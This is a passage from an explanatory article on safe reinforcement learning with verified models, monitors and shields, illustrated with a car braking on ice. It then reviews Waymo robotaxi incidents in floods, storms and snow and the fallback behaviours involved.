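3. If it doesn't, choose any action at all.
4. Observe the result and update the policy as usual.

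A theorem guarantees that if the model is accurate for every permitted action, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even while it is learning. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because it only restricts which actions the agent can choose. The proof provides a set of safe actions, and the agent learns which of them is most useful.

Step 3 lets the agent look for better actions once observations contradict the model, because the proof no longer shows that the model's recommended actions are safe, and following them could even be harmful. The agent has no guarantee of finding better ones.

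The team tested the method on a simulated cruise-control system that follows another car. The follower may always increase the gap, but may reduce it only if it could still avoid a collision afterwards. The proof requires the initial gap to be at least v²/(2A), where v is the closing speed and A is the rate at which the follower can slow down relative to the car ahead. This is the stopping-distance formula with A in place of μg, so the friction coefficient μ affects the required gap only through A.

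The table shows how the trained policies behaved from each of the 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps. In the disturbed version, the gap had a 5 per cent chance of shrinking by 2 units.

| Environment | Learning method | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
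| Disturbed | Justified Speculative Control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed | Ordinary learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The zero in the first row agrees with the theorem. But the safe policy lost the car ahead from 96 per cent of the starting states, as a policy would if it kept increasing the gap. Ordinary learning crashed from about four in five states and didn't improve between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, so it is a weak baseline. Fulton and Platzer describe the experiments as preliminary.

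A variant rewarded the agent for returning to situations that the model describes well. With disturbances at a rate of 50 per cent, the agent crashed from 34 starting states instead of 41. At 5 per cent, it crashed from 2 instead of 3. The effect was small, and it was measured in a world where disturbances were brief and the model was correct again afterwards.

Ice is different because the model stays wrong, and the published algorithm checks only the last transition. When the car brakes hard on ice, the monitor's check fails and the agent may take any action. If the car then coasts, its motion matches the model again, the check passes, and the agent goes back to actions that the proof allows on dry road.

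### Keeping several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addressed this weakness. Its agent starts with a set of candidate models, each with a controller proved safe under that model. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and permanently removes any candidate that an observation contradicts. Fulton and Platzer call this model update learning.

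The designer builds the set by starting from one model and changing its equations, controller and proof together. For instance, one change adds a disturbance to the motion and makes the controller keep a larger distance to allow for it. Another makes a fixed obstacle move in a circle. The team also has a procedure that derives linear equations, a controller and a proof directly from recorded data.

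An active version of the method gives priority to actions that will rule out a wrong candidate model. Suppose the braking car has three candidates, with friction coefficients of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. With 50 m of clear road, the car starts at 9.9 m/s, the safe speed on ice. Full braking is safe under all three models if nobody is close behind, and the models predict decelerations of 7.8, 2.9 and 1.0 m/s². If the car measures a deceleration of 2.9 m/s², it can remove the other two candidates and speed up to 17.2 m/s.

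The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate. Observations never rule out that model, so the agent always respects its limits. Another theorem guarantees that the active version eventually removes every wrong candidate if every state has an action that is safe under all the models and reveals that the candidate is wrong. A car in dense traffic, for example, may have no such action.

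In a cruise-control test, an unknown factor multiplied the follower's acceleration and stayed constant within each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, model update learning had no violations and earned more reward, while Justified Speculative Control had 204 more crashes. The test fairly compares the two methods when the true model differs from the designer's first guess but is still on the list of candidate models. The team translated the monitors into Python by hand and simplified continuous motion into steps, so the formal proof doesn't cover the exact program tested. According to the paper, there is a verified way to compile such models.

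The list of candidates has to include the true μ. If the true μ is 0.2, a full stop produces a deceleration of 2.0 m/s², which contradicts all three candidates. The published algorithm then checks each action against an empty set of models, so every action passes. The theorem assumes that this case does not occur, but a designer should program an explicit response to it, such as restoring the full set and slowing down.

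The same thing happens when the road changes, as it does with SBSRL and the other methods that never restore a discarded model. For tasks with separate stages, such as crossing a junction and then passing a pedestrian crossing, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models at the start of each stage. Every stage must then end in a state that is safe under all of the next stage's models. The car would have to slow to 9.9 m/s before each new stretch of road.

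### From a list of models to bounds and hidden states

Later methods have mostly replaced the short list with ranges that are less likely to exclude the true model, such as the parameter bounds of Feng and colleagues or the probability intervals of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. For example, bounds on μ can include a true value of 0.2 that falls between two listed values.

Carr and colleagues instead treated the missing fact as part of the state. Their estimator keeps the set of all states the system could be in, given its past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if every set that might result is still safe. If the designer includes the road surface in the state, the set might contain "dry" and "ice", and a hard stop would remove one of them. Unlike a discarded candidate model, "ice" can return to the set later if the model allows the surface to change.

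The shield doesn't use the probabilities of the states in the set. A one-in-a-million chance of ice restricts the car as much as an even chance does. The agent therefore doesn't need to estimate how common ice is, but it must drive as if on ice until an observation rules ice out, and again whenever ice could have returned.

### When the fallback depends on the missing fact

All these methods need a fallback policy for when no model fits. For a car, this is usually to brake to a stop, which works only if the road provides enough friction. A car that discovers ice by braking lacks that friction, so its fallback won't work.

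Faster detection doesn't help once the car has started an emergency stop, because the alarm only triggers the full braking that is already under way. A car that assumes a friction coefficient μ of 0.3 and travels at 17.2 m/s needs 150 m to stop on ice but can see only 50 m ahead. It would have to detect the ice 100 m, or almost 6 s, before the obstacle comes into view, when the road still looks clear and every prediction is correct. An assessor should therefore ask how long detection takes, how long the fallback takes on the worst road, and whether the car can complete both within the distance it can see.

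Other fallbacks depend on different assumptions. Pulling over requires a clear roadside and enough grip to steer. A request to a remote operator requires a working connection and time for someone to answer. Stopping in the lane works only if a stationary car does no harm there.

Regulation uses the same idea. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that under EU rules, an automated car's approval specifies the weather in which it may operate, and the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of those conditions. This rule assumes that the car notices the boundary and can still complete the manoeuvre, but it may be unable to do either in a flooded underpass or on a frozen bridge.

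### Weather limits on driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis have to handle the same missing facts on public roads, and the company and its regulator have published some of what went wrong. Driverless taxis don't necessarily use safe reinforcement learning or shields, so their record isn't a test of those methods.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, states that the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

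Here the car detected the danger but responded wrongly. Slowing down is a sensible compromise if the water might be only a shallow puddle, but it doesn't protect a car from deep water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The same day, the company barred its cars from driving in more weather conditions and changed its maps to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. It made these changes before it had improved how the cars drove, and a letter of 11 May from the regulator, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes the final remedy as still under development.

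The new restrictions didn't prevent a similar failure in Atlanta a month later. In CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*, the company explains that heavy rain came so quickly that an empty car stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning. A restriction that depends on forecasts can't take effect until the forecast is issued. AccuWeather also describes a Waymo car that drove a local reporter through flooded roads several times and left her stranded.

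Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* dates the Atlanta storm to 20 May and Waymo's announcement to 21 May. By then, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and had already paused it in San Antonio. AccuWeather also lists Nashville, bringing the total to six cities.

Stopping also caused problems in San Francisco. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that on 18 November 2026 one Waymo car blocked a flooded junction and another stood disabled on a flooded road. The company suspended service at about 11 a.m. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that five days later the company paused service at 4 a.m., before the expected heavy rain and flooding, after several days of talks with the city.

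Waymo cars had stopped there before for a reason unrelated to weather. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that they halted in the middle of city streets during a power cut in December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company paused service and told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves.

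In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith uses this event to argue for changing the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation. Under the standard, a highly automated car is expected to reach a "minimal risk condition" when it can't continue. Smith wants the definition to include a minimum requirement, because the cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. In safety-filter terms, the designer had included stopped states in the safe set without considering where the car would stop.

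The power cut also shows why the cars in a fleet don't fail independently. One stopped car is a nuisance, but hundreds that stop for the same reason can block an ambulance. Semafor reports that at least a hundred driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in one city in April 2026. Even an accurate failure rate per car doesn't measure the risk of many cars stopping at once.

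The public record on snow mostly describes conditions that Waymo had not yet approved. In July 2025, a Waymo manager told officials in Boston that the company had not validated its cars for driverless operation in snow (The Denver Gazette, 2025). In October 2025, Waymo wrote that its system could tell snow, slush and ice from normal road, slow down when it detected lower traction, and share its findings with other cars in the city. Waymo didn't publish how often the system mistakes ice for normal road, which a braking filter would need. The next month, Waymo (2025) was still validating its newest system for snow and ice as it prepared to operate in Minneapolis.

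Waymo opened its Denver service to the public in September 2026 (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, averages less than five. The Next Web notes that Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo was still testing them in winter conditions in late November.
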